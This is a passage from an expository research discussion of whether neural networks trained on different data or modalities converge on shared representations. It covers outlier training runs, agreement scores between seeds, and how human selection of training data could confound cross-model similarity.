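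Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten largest models were outliers in accuracy and had sudden jumps in training error. Leaving them out reduces the number of pairs from 45 to 28 and would probably raise the ceiling, so researchers should decide how to treat such runs before calculating any similarity. Even the ordinary runs, which differed in seed, agreed only moderately on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

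For images, researchers could start by comparing the three networks that Raugel and colleagues trained on different kinds of pictures. A high similarity score would be more informative than a low one, particularly if it were well above the score of the same networks before training. A low score would be hard to interpret because the pictures have so little content in common.

### Can two sources be fully independent?

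*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* concedes that for today's large models "complete independence of training data is unattainable". It argues that shared data can't fully explain its results, partly because vision and language models have few training examples in common. But the same people may have selected the data for both kinds of model even when the examples differ. For instance, one editor may have chosen both a photograph and the article beside it. The paper acknowledges that nobody has fully separated the effects of shared data from those of a shared world.

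Every corpus reflects human interests, but researchers can vary how strongly those interests shape it. Someone chooses to take each holiday photograph. With a wildlife camera, someone chooses the location once, and animals then trigger the pictures. A satellite that photographs an entire region on a fixed schedule involves even less selection.

If networks agree less about the same animals or landscapes as human selection decreases, human choices probably caused some of the agreement. If agreement stays the same, those choices are a less likely cause. Neither result would settle whether networks have found structure that exists independently of human interests, because people also build the sensors, choose the test pictures and decide which pictures show the same thing.
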